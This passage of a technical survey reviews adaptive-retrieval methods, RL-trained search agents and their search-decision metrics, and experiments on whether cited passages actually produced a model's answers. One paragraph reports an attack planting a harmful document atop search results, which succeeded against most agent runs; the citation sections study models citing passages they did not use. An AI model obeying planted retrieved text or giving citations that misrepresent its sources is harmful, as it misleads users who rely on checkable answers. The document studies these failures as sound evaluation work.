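Researchers have reproduced most of Self-RAG's question-answering results. In *Open-RAG*, Islam, Rahman and colleagues (2024) list scores of 54.9% on PopQA, 66.1% on TriviaQA and 72.0% on PubHealth for the 7-billion-parameter model, all within half a point of the original results. Self-RAG did much worse on questions that require several documents. It scored 40.2% on HotpotQA, against 63.3% for Open-RAG, which starts from the same Llama 2 model. Islam and colleagues attribute Self-RAG's lower score to its lack of training with misleading passages, although Open-RAG had also trained on HotpotQA examples.

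Recent papers mainly use Self-RAG's scores for comparison. In *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026) asked models to complete facts such as where a person studied. They sorted the facts by how often the two names in each fact appear together in a sentence of the datastore. Self-RAG's accuracy fell from 60.8% on frequent pairs to 43.0% on rare ones. Their method, RC-RAG, adds paraphrases of the relation (such as "alma mater" for "educated at") to the search and to later steps. RC-RAG's accuracy fell only from 60.8% to 52.8% when an unmodified Llama 2 7B chat model wrote the answers, though it also used GPT-4o mini to summarize the passages.

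The gap on rare facts could come from Self-RAG's search results, how it reads them, or its decisions not to search. Alam and colleagues don't report how often Self-RAG retrieved, so we can't determine the cause from the scores.

*Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) measures what share of the relevant passages appear among the top five. Averaged over six question sets, Self-RAG found 63.1%, almost the same as ordinary retrieval with a step that favours varied passages (63.3%), while the paper's new method found 72.0%. Self-RAG's result is unsurprising because its training teaches the generator to grade passages but leaves the retriever unchanged. The measure doesn't test whether Self-RAG searches at the right time.

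Corrective RAG (CRAG), which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids much of this problem by making its main decision after the first search. If the passages from the datastore look poor, it searches the web instead. Judging actual search results is easier than predicting from the question alone whether a search will help. But CRAG searches every time, and it doesn't check whether the model could have answered without searching.

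### Better labels for the same decision

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) credits Self-RAG with giving models two abilities, selective retrieval and self-evaluation, and describes these as more important than the reflection tokens. Later work on selective retrieval has mostly used evidence about the model that will answer, rather than GPT-4's judgment, to decide when to retrieve.

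Islam and colleagues argue that one language model can't fully judge when another needs retrieval, because the two know different things. They trained Open-RAG on Self-RAG's 150,000 examples and 28,000 new ones, but changed how it decides. The model first drafts an answer without passages and retrieves only if its confidence in the draft is too low. One of their two measures is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the draft's $m$ tokens:

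$$c = \sqrt[m]{\prod_{i=1}^{m} p(o_i \mid x, o_{<i})}$$

A two-token draft with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a confidence of 0.6, so the system would retrieve if the threshold were 0.7. Accuracy on PopQA, TriviaQA and PubHealth rose with this confidence measure, but not with the probability of Self-RAG's retrieval token. On PubHealth, skipping retrieval for confident drafts gave about 1% higher accuracy than always retrieving. However, the model has to write a draft for every question, including those it then answers with retrieval.

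Training on better labels can make the draft unnecessary. In *Self-Routing RAG*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) derive each label from the model's own performance. For each training question, the model writes five short passages from memory, and a retriever finds five in Wikipedia. Wu and colleagues rank all ten by how probable each makes the correct answer. If at least three of the top five come from the model's memory, the label is "own knowledge"; otherwise it is "retrieve".

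They applied this to 53,042 examples from the factual and scientific part of Self-RAG's training data. Across three models, 46.9% of the labels were "own knowledge". GPT-4 would presumably have recommended retrieval for many of those questions, since its prompt includes an example that answers "yes" to retrieval for the capital of France.

Training on the new labels gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 8.5% better results than the selective-retrieval baseline, with 26% fewer retrievals. Another model improved by 2.1% with 40% fewer retrievals, and a third by 4.7% with 21% fewer. The new system also writes out what it knows before answering, so better decisions about when to retrieve don't explain all of the improvement. When the system uses a passage it wrote from memory, it has no document to cite.

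Other methods don't fine-tune the model. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) uses signals the model already produces, such as the gap in probability between its two most likely next tokens, to decide once whether to retrieve. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) trains separate predictors on the difference between a model's answers with and without retrieval, and retrieves only when they predict a gain. On three question-answering datasets, nearly every version of this approach beat always retrieving. Training on a model's own results can therefore produce useful retrieval decisions, which training on another model's labels did not do for Self-RAG.

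These methods make one decision per question, before the final answer begins, so they can't adjust when the first search shows that a second is needed. This often happens with questions that combine several facts.

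## Search-R1 and its successors: learning when to search by reinforcement

To answer "Who was mayor of Port Ellery when its lighthouse opened?", a model has to find the year before it can look up the mayor. A *search agent* can do this because it issues queries as it reasons and reads the results before deciding what to do next.

Self-RAG learned to retrieve by copying another model's labels, whereas *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used *reinforcement learning*. In this method, a model attempts a task many times and receives a numerical *reward* for each attempt. Training then adjusts the weights to favor the choices made in high-reward attempts over those in low-reward ones. This requires only questions with known answers, and the model learns from the rewards when a search helps. *ReSearch* (2025), released the same month, also trained a search agent this way, with no examples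 of reasoning steps to imitate.

### The loop and the reward

Search-R1's prompt tells the model to reason first, and to search as often as it wants if it lacks some knowledge. Each attempt then runs as a loop:

1. The model writes some reasoning, followed by either a search query or a final answer, which it puts between special markers.
2. If it wrote a query, the system runs the search and inserts the top three passages into the text.
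3. The model continues writing with those passages in its context.
4. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

For the question about the mayor, the model might search for the year the lighthouse opened, read "1874", search for the mayor of Port Ellery in 1874, and answer with the name it finds.

The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The model gets no credit for a good query or a relevant passage. Training maximizes

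$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over questions $x$ and attempts $y$. The second is a penalty that grows as the trained model $\pi_\theta$ moves away from the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

GRPO, one of the two training algorithms that Jin and colleagues tried, makes a group of attempts at the same question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

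$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If two of five attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each correct attempt gets +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82, so training makes the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable. If all five attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. The other algorithm, PPO, uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. PPO learned more slowly than GRPO but stayed stable, while GRPO's reward eventually collapsed, so PPO became the default.

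An attempt to answer a question also contains retrieved text, which the model didn't write. If those tokens counted toward the training loss, a correct answer would raise the probability of every word in the passages, whether or not it was useful. Jin and colleagues therefore masked the retrieved tokens out of the loss, which raised average accuracy from 34.3% to 43.1%.

### Scores against prompting and ordinary retrieval

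These are exact-match scores for models with 7 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 family. The average covers seven question sets, and the datastore is a 2018 copy of Wikipedia:

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer from memory | 13.4 | 18.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| Search-o1 (prompted to search while reasoning) | 15.1 | 18.7 | 5.8 | 20.6 |
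| IRCoT (prompted to alternate reasoning and retrieval) | 22.4 | 13.3 | 7.2 | 23.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 29.7 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 27.6 |
| Ordinary retrieval, one search | 34.9 | 29.9 | 5.8 | 30.4 |
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 43.3 | 19.6 | 43.1 |

Search-R1 scored an average of 12.7 points higher than ordinary retrieval, with a large gain on MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts. But the ordinary retrieval system wasn't trained on these tasks, and reinforcement learning helps even without a search engine, probably in part by teaching the model to give the short answers that exact match requires. Search-R1's 15.5-point lead over the model trained without search is a better estimate of what searching added. Jin and colleagues didn't include a model trained by reinforcement with one fixed search per question, which would show how much of this lead came from choosing the searches.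 The gain over ordinary retrieval was smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model (32.5% against 27.0%).

A reward for the final answer alone gives a lucky guess the same credit as an answer based on good evidence. R-Search also rewards the evidence. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), a separate model answers the question from the evidence the agent gathered, and the evidence reward is the word overlap between that answer and the reference answer.

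### An agent that searches every time

In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) retested the released 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 and found that it searched on every question. By their count, it could have answered 27.6% of the questions from memory.

The exact-match reward makes unnecessary searching likely because it doesn't penalise searches. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts from memory and 70% of its attempts with a search. The attempts with a search receive a higher average reward, so training favours them even though the gain is small. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report this pattern in their own training run. Attempts without a search had almost disappeared by step 50. Later in the run, about half of all searches came after the agent had already found enough evidence.

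To measure how well an agent decides, Lin and colleagues check whether the model can answer each question from memory. A correct answer from memory makes the question "search not needed", which they treat as the positive class. Every decision then falls into one of four groups:

| Outcome | Search-R1 | Trained without search |
|---|---|---|
| Answered from memory, search not needed (true positive) | 0.0% | 27.6% |
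| Searched, search not needed (false negative) | 27.6% | 0.0% |
| Answered from memory, search needed (false positive) | 0.0% | 72.4% |
| Searched, search needed (true negative) | 72.4% | 0.0% |

*Precision* is the share of answers given from memory that were correct. *Recall* is the share of the questions answerable from memory on which the model skipped the search. The *search-decision F1 score* is their harmonic mean:

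$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Search-R1 has no true positives, so its score is 0. The model trained without search has a precision of 27.6% and a recall of 100%, so its score should be 2 × 0.276 × 1 / 1.276, or 43.3%, but the published table gives 27.6%.

Averaging across question sets doesn't explain the difference. The scores that Jin and colleagues report for a model trained this way also average 27.6%, and computing F1 separately for each of their seven sets gives an average of about 42%. In Lin and colleagues' main results, every model that never searches has the same F1 score and accuracy on every set. Accuracy equals precision for such a model, so the table's F1 scores seem to be precision scores.

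The 27.6% figure for Search-R1 is also uncertain. The definition requires testing each model's own memory, and two separately trained models are unlikely to have the same percentage to one decimal place. The figure may apply only to the model trained without search.

Search-R1 models also vary. In tests by Tang and colleagues, a version based on the instruction-tuned Qwen model searched on 82.8% of the questions it could answer from memory.

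### Penalties per search: OTC and IKEA

The simplest remedy is to lower the reward with each search. Lin and colleagues tested a version that gives a correct answer a reward of $1 - 0.05N$, where $N$ is the number of searches, and a wrong answer 0. A correct answer then receives 1 if the model answers from memory and 0.90 if it searches twice.

This is a simplified form of OTC (short for "optimal tool calls"), which Hongru Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, introduced. OTC compares the number of searches with the smallest number that has led to a correct answer to the same question. If the model has already succeeded without searching, OTC multiplies the reward for a correct answer with $m$ searches by

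$$\cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m + c}\right)$$

If the constant $c$ is 4, for example, the factor is 1 for no searches, 0.87 for one and 0.71 for two. Wang and colleagues report up to 68.3% fewer tool calls with comparable accuracy. *CARE-PO* (2026) criticizes the comparison because it depends on the model's own attempts, so the target drifts as the model changes.

IKEA also pays a little for searching when the answer turns out to be wrong. With the settings that Lin and colleagues used and a limit of three searches, the rewards are:

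| Searches | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The 0.05 encourages the model to keep searching on questions it can't yet answer. IKEA also trains on a balanced mix of questions that the model can and can't answer from memory, as *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) explains.

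The small reward appears to matter. Lin and colleagues gave their agents questions that no model could answer from memory. IKEA searched on 97.0% of them, but the model with the plain penalty searched on only 43.3%. That model had apparently learned to avoid searching, but not to recognize when it could answer without searching.

A fixed penalty can also ruin training. When Tang and colleagues applied one, searches fell sharply, accuracy stayed below that of ordinary reward training, and the run collapsed around step 250. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) likewise criticizes aggressive efficiency penalties for causing instability. IKEA is also sensitive to its training settings. Its search-decision F1 was 12.4% with the original settings and 47.6% with those that Lin and colleagues chose.

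### AdaSearch: separating the decision from the answer

When the reward includes a penalty for searching, a single number trains the model both to answer and to decide whether to search. If an attempt fails, that number doesn't show which of the two went wrong. AdaSearch trains the two skills in separate stages, each with a reward of 1 or 0.

In the first stage, the model makes ten attempts at each question from memory and five with search. GRPO compares each attempt only with others of the same kind, so the model practises both skills without having to choose between them.

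For the second stage, Lin and colleagues have the model answer each training question several times from memory. If at least half the answers are correct, the label is "yes", meaning that the model's own knowledge is enough. Otherwise it is "no". The model then reasons about its own knowledge, outputs "yes" or "no", and receives a reward if its output matches the label. When a user asks a question, the model makes this assessment first. The result determines whether the model then starts afresh with a prompt that permits searching or one that requires an answer from memory.

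These labels depend on the model's own performance, like those of Self-Routing RAG and unlike Self-RAG's labels from GPT-4. Lin and colleagues compared the methods on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Method | Exact match | Searches per question | Search-decision F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1 | 1.64 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Fixed penalty, similar to OTC | 33.2 | 0.77 | 47.3 | 69.7 |
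| IKEA | 35.3 | 0.88 | 47.7 | 70.3 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 1.08 | 54.0 | 76.3 |

*Balanced accuracy* averages the share of correct decisions on questions that need a search and the share on questions that don't. Always searching and never searching both score 50%. Always searching has an F1 of 0, while never searching would have an F1 of about 36% on this model once the error in the table is corrected. Balanced accuracy is therefore the fairer measure, and AdaSearch leads on that as well.

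Its advantage is smaller if we look only at accuracy and the number of searches. AdaSearch was 2.1 points less accurate than Search-R1 and made 0.56 fewer searches per question, while IKEA was 2.8 points less accurate and made 0.76 fewer. The accuracy lost per search saved was nearly the same for both, and considerably larger for the fixed penalty.

The setting with the highest F1 score doesn't give the most accurate answers either. When Lin and colleagues required 90% of the sampled answers to be correct before labelling a question "yes", F1 fell from 54.0% to 46.2%, but answer accuracy rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, with 0.13 more searches per question.

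One reason is that the metric measures whether memory fails, not whether a search would succeed. If the datastore has no record of Port Ellery's mayors, a model that doesn't know the mayor still "needs" a search by this metric, although the search won't help. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, 2026) separates the need for a tool from its usefulness and finds that models often misjudge both. Small estimators that use the model's hidden states made better decisions for most of the open models tested.

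### SAAS: attempts with and without search

SAAS, from May 2026, checks whether search helps while training is under way. For each training question, the current model makes one group of attempts with search disabled and another with search enabled. Tang and colleagues then set the penalty for a correct answer that used $N$ searches:

| Result of the two groups | Category | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
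| At least two correct answers without search | search not needed | $\alpha N$ |
| None correct without search, at least one correct with it | search needed | $\alpha (N - N_{\min})$ |
| Anything else | undetermined | none |

$N_{\min}$ is the smallest number of searches in any correct attempt, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. If the model needs two searches to find the mayor, those two carry no penalty and a third carries a penalty of $\alpha$. If it can name the mayor without searching, every search is penalized. Wrong answers carry no search penalty, so the model can't gain by replacing a failed search with a guess.

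The penalties start only after accuracy on held-out questions has stopped improving. Until then, the model trains for correct answers alone and learns how to use the search engine.

Tang and colleagues update the categories during training because the model's abilities change. In their preliminary run, the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. The model may just have become better at recalling what it already knew, since reinforcement learning without any search also improves answers from memory. The rise therefore doesn't show that retrieved facts had entered the weights.

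SAAS made fewer searches than Search-R1 and was more accurate. A language model judged the answers here, so the scores aren't comparable with the exact-match figures above:

| System | Accuracy, 3B | Searches, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Searches, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2 | 1.47 | 42.9 | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6 | 1.89 | 49.8 | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8 | 1.13 | 48.7 | 0.97 |

HiPRAG, which rewards individual search steps for finding informative passages, was slightly more accurate at the larger size but made more than twice as many searches.

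SAAS also gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference, so we can't attribute its whole gain over Search-R1 to better search decisions. Its training curves are clearer evidence that its search decisions improved. When the penalties began, the average number of searches fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0, while answer quality dipped slightly and then held steady, so many of the earlier searches had evidently contributed little. The smaller model's accuracy dropped from 45.8% to 40.9% when the penalties applied from the start of training, and to 42.8% when the categories were set before training and never updated.

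SAAS still searched on 45.9% of the questions that the 7-billion-parameter model could answer from memory. It was better at stopping, since only 6.3% of its searches were redundant, compared with 18.9% of Search-R1's.

### R1-Searcher++: putting retrieved facts into the weights

The other remedies teach a model to use what it already knows. In *R1-Searcher++*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also try to add to that knowledge, so that the model has less to look up later. They call the system *Smart-Searcher* in the published version.

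They first fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 805 examples, which teach it to mark each step as internal knowledge or an external search. Reinforcement learning follows, with 16 attempts per question. Besides the reward for a correct answer, the correct attempt with the fewest searches gets a bonus of

$$\min(2\sigma^2, \eta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the number of searches across the attempts and $\eta$ is a cap. If correct attempts used one, two and three searches, the variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.67 and the bonus is 1.33 before the cap. If every attempt used two searches, there is no bonus, because the attempts give no sign that the model could manage with fewer.

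The memorization step starts from correct attempts that used retrieved documents. A second model reads the question and those documents and writes out a solution that contains no search. If its answer is correct, the solution becomes an ordinary training example for the agent:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{J}_{\text{mask}} + \mu\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{M}}$$

The first term is the reinforcement objective, which still masks the retrieved text. The second is the next-token loss on the rewritten solutions, and $\mu$ keeps it from dominating. A fact that masking kept out of the loss can therefore re-enter it through a rewritten solution. Limited memory training has the opposite aim.

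On four sets of multi-step questions, R1-Searcher++ scored 55.2% with 1.61 searches per question, according to a language model acting as judge. R1-Searcher, the team's earlier agent, scored 52.9% with 2.30, and Search-R1 scored 48.6% with 3.42. The advantage in accuracy over R1-Searcher depends on the judge. Averaging the word-overlap scores for the four sets gives 53.7% for the new system and 54.5% for the old one. (The averages printed in the paper, 45.3% and 45.6%, don't match its own rows.)

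Song and colleagues also trained versions without the bonus, the memorization step or both, and the results show which of them reduced the searches:

| Version | Bamboogle, accuracy | Bamboogle, searches | MuSiQue, accuracy | MuSiQue, searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54.4 | 1.92 | 31.2 | 2.40 |
| Memorization only | 56.8 | 1.91 | 32.4 | 2.37 |
| Bonus only | 57.2 | 1.84 | 29.4 | 2.09 |
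| Both | 59.2 | 1.74 | 32.8 | 2.06 |

Memorization alone hardly changed the number of searches, but the bonus had a larger effect, especially on MuSiQue. Song and colleagues conclude that the memorization step turns retrieved content into internal knowledge, but these figures are weak evidence for that. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the 2.4 points that memorization added there amount to three more correct answers.

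The test may also have been unsuitable, because the memorized facts came from training questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, while Bamboogle and MuSiQue largely need other facts. To see whether later lookups fall, an experimenter would ask the model about the memorized facts themselves, without retrieval, before and after training.

The reduction in searches almost disappeared when R1-Searcher++ used Google on the live web. It made 1.70 searches per Bamboogle question, compared with 1.72 for R1-Searcher, but was more accurate (76.0% against 68.8%).

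Memorizing search results can put false details into a model's weights, where an operator can't correct them by editing the datastore. Song and colleagues assume that retrieved knowledge is entirely correct and filter only by whether the final answer is right, so the model could memorize a false detail that didn't affect the answer.

### Whether fewer searches are better

Lin and colleagues estimate that, at Google's price of $5 per 1,000 queries, searches for their full test collection of roughly 52,000 questions would cost $424 with Search-R1 and $279 with AdaSearch. AdaSearch was also 20% faster, even with its extra assessment step.

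Each search can also bring in false or malicious text. In another test, Lin and colleagues placed a harmful document at the top of the first search results. The attack succeeded in 91.7% of cases against Search-R1 and 76.7% against AdaSearch. But Search-R1 searched in 97% of these cases and AdaSearch in 80%. If the attack works only when the agent searches, it succeeded in about 95% of the cases where each agent searched. AdaSearch was therefore safer only because it read the document less often.

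The first argument for searching more is accuracy. AdaSearch's precision averaged 45.1%, so more than half of the answers it gave from memory were wrong by exact match. Searching would also have failed on some of those questions, but a reader who gets a wrong answer from memory has no passage that might reveal the error.

These tests also make a model's memory look more dependable than it would be in use. Because the questions and reference answers are fixed, a model can score well by confidently giving an answer that is now outdated. A question about who currently holds an office, for example, requires a search even if the model gives the same name every time.

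When an agent searches, its answer comes with passages that a reader can check, although the agent may not have relied on them. An answer from memory has no such passages, and attaching one afterwards would be post-rationalization. An operator who needs checkable answers therefore has a reason to want searches that all these methods treat as waste. SAAS's penalty for redundant searches suits this operator better than its penalty for unnecessary ones, because the redundancy penalty still leaves the agent with the evidence it needs.

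Alternatively, the agent can answer from memory and tell the reader it did so. *SOAR* (2026) uses a prompt that requires the agent to state whether its answer came from internal or external knowledge. If that statement is accurate, readers know which answers to check for themselves. But the model generates the statement like any other text, so it needs to be tested, as a citation does, for whether it reflects what the model relied on.

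## Whether a cited passage produced the answer: planting tests and internal analysis

A post-rationalized citation looks the same as a faithful one, so to tell them apart researchers have to change what the model reads and see whether the citation changes, or look inside the network while it cites. They have now done both, mostly in 2026 and mostly on small models.

### A definition with a causal condition

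Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation: the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement.

Their example is a model that has to name the capital of Germany. Document 1 states that it is Berlin, and document 2 states that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that recalls the answer from training may cite document 1, and that citation would be correct but post-rationalized. It could also cite document 2 just because the word "Berlin" appears there, and that citation would be post-rationalized and wrong.

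No single test can establish the causal condition, so Wallat and colleagues derive two consequences of a citation being faithful. The first is that if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or get it from somewhere else. The second, which they tested, is that if someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation shouldn't change.

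### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

The experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. For each question from Natural Questions, the model received five Wikipedia passages. Cohere's prompt template has the model predict which documents are relevant and which it should cite, then write the answer first without citations and then with them.

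Command R+ attaches each citation to a particular phrase, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". In the *planting test*, the experimenters copy such a phrase to the end of another document and ask the question again. The phrase alone states no fact, so its presence is not a good reason to cite that document.

| Where the phrase was planted | Cited for the same phrase |
|---|---|
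| A random document | 12% (116 of 936) |
| A document judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document cited for something else | 55% |

These figures cover only the runs in which the old phrase reappeared in the new answer, 63% to 70% of the total.

The test measures how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, not how often an ordinary answer cites a document the model didn't use. It therefore doesn't support Wallat and colleagues' summary that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so in some of these cases the planted document may have been cited alongside the original without replacing it.

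### The control without planting

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control. In one case, they asked the model who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*, and it named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. They then copied just four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the Ledger passage was still in its input.

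The prompt requires exactly one citation at the end of each sentence, so the model can cite the planted passage only by dropping the original citation. The researchers always plant the sentence's four-word span with the most characters. They then find the sentence in the new answer that best matches the old one and check which passage it cites.

They planted words in three kinds of passage:

- **Uncited:** a retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite. This is their main measure.
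- **Cited elsewhere:** a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence.
- **Random:** a passage from another question, which takes the place of an uncited one.

A raw count credits the planted words with every citation of that passage, including any that the model would have made anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate from a control run, which has the same input without the planted words:

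$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

For uncited passages, the control rate must be zero. Deleting the four words restores the original input, and because the model always chooses the most probable next token, it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite the passage. On Natural Questions, the model cited the planted passage for 52 of 371 sentences. Subtracting the control rate of zero gives an attributable rate of 14.0%.

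When words are planted in a random passage, both the passage and the planted words are new to the input, so Khan and Bhuyan had to control for the passage itself. Across all their models, the random passage was cited in only 17 of 7,625 control cases. On HAGRID, one of the other question sets, the attributable rate is 37/433 − 4/433, or 7.6%.

The control matters most when the model already cites the planted passage elsewhere in its answer. On Natural Questions, if we count only citations for the sentence that supplied the planted words, the result is 9 of 69 against 0 of 69 in the control, or 13.0%. If we count any citation of the planted passage in the new answer, the result is 58 of 69, or 84%, which would suggest widespread post-rationalization if there were no control. The control gives 69 of 69 because the experimenters had selected passages that the model was already citing, so the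 attributable rate is −15.9 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues also matched citations to the planted phrase, so counting citations elsewhere in the answer doesn't explain their 55%.

These are the attributable rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Question set | Uncited passage | 95% interval | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.4 to 17.8 | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 6.2 to 12.0 | 4.4% |
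| HAGRID | 14.8% | 11.8 to 18.2 | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 1.8 to 3.9 | 2.1% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the rate at about one cited sentence in seven for questions based on Wikipedia, the source for every set here except RAGTruth. The three sets together give 145 of 1,123 sentences, which is closer to one in eight. RAGTruth uses web text and has longer answers, and the experiment can't show which of these lowers the rate. Either way, a rate measured on one collection of documents doesn't describe the model in general.

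### Search agents compared with their base model

Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and their reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. Khan and Bhuyan gave all four models the same passages and the same prompt, and planted words in uncited passages:

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
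| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

To isolate what changed after the base model, they compute a *difference in differences*, the agent's attributable rate minus the base model's. For R-Search on RAGTruth:

$$\left(\frac{52}{879} - 0\right) - \left(\frac{25}{864} - 0\right) = 5.9\% - 2.9\% = 3.0 \text{ points}$$

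The 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 4.8 points, and the p-value is 0.002 after a correction for testing three agents. This is the only significant result among the twelve comparisons. No agent improved measurably on any question set.

R-Search had a higher rate than the base model on all four sets. But when the experimenters planted words in random passages, or counted citations anywhere in the answer, none of its differences from the base model was significant. R-Search probably got slightly worse at this test, though how much is uncertain.

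There was no improvement because none of these agents' rewards depends on citations, so an agent that attaches the wrong passage to a correct sentence is not penalized. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to the reward.

Their result does not rule out moderate effects, because the samples could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more. On Natural Questions, a drop that size would halve the base model's rate. The interval for Search-R1 there runs from −6.9 to +4.2 points, so its training could have removed nearly half of the moved citations or increased them by almost a third.

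The agents also couldn't search, because Khan and Bhuyan fixed the passages so that differences in searching wouldn't affect the comparison. This took the agents out of the setting they had trained for. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of Natural Questions and 52% of QAMPARI questions, compared with 30% and 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. Its rates cover only the questions it did answer. An agent that chose its own queries might be better or worse at tracking which result it used.

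The comparison also does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Unlike the base model, each agent had further training, trained on retrieval tasks, and learned by reinforcement. Testing whether reinforcement made R-Search worse would require a fourth model, fine-tuned on the same data without reinforcement.

### What a moved citation means

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that cites the planted passage may simply be following its prompt, which tells it to answer using only the numbered passages. After the planting, that passage does contain words from the model's answer. They haven't checked a sample of cases by hand to see how often this reading is plausible.

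It isn't very plausible in the Ledger case, because "Heath Ledger plays the" breaks off before the role and a passage stating the whole fact was available. But the rule for choosing the four words is based only on their length, so in other cases they may contain the complete answer. A reader might then accept either passage as a source.

A moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan write that the model knew who played the Joker, but the Ledger passage was in its input both times. The model may have taken the name from that passage and then chosen its citation by matching words. The new citation would still be unfaithful, because the cartoon passage didn't produce the answer, but the only error would be in the citation.

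Conversely, a citation that stays in place isn't necessarily faithful. A model that recalls "Heath Ledger" and looks for matching words may cite the Ledger article because it contains more of them. The 14.0% therefore measures how easily copied wording can redirect a citation, which is fairly easy to do in a model of this kind. It is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of ordinary citations that name an unused passage.

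### Altering the fact under the citation

To find out where the answer came from, the experimenter has to change the fact itself. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this for citations in November 2026. They took answers containing a number that also appeared in the passages, usually a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. If the model repeated the original number, they counted the answer as coming from memory. These are the rates on ASQA:

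| Model | Answers from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% |

In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same as for answers taken from the passages. Readers therefore could not tell from the presence of a citation whether an answer came from the cited passage or from memory.

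The rates depend heavily on how far the false number is from the true one. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years (the setting in the table) and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. In some of these cases, the model may therefore have discounted the passage as implausible, which is different from not using it.

An earlier version of the test replaced the numbers in the passages but not in their titles. A model could read "2016 Summer Olympics" in a title and repeat the year, and the test would wrongly count the answer as coming from memory. Replacing the numbers in the titles too roughly halved the rates of answers counted as memory.

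In about a quarter of all cases, the 14-billion-parameter model reported the number in the passage, gave the number it had learned in training and wrote that the source seemed wrong. The test hadn't allowed for this kind of answer, which the smaller Qwen models almost never gave. Such an answer is more useful to the reader than a citation because it reveals the conflict.

Khan and Bhuyan used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Planted words moved 14.0% of its citations on Natural Questions, while 8.2% of its numbers on ASQA came from memory. The comparison is rough because the questions differ and a model may rely more on memory when no passage contradicts it. But it suggests that some citations move even when the model took its answer from a passage.

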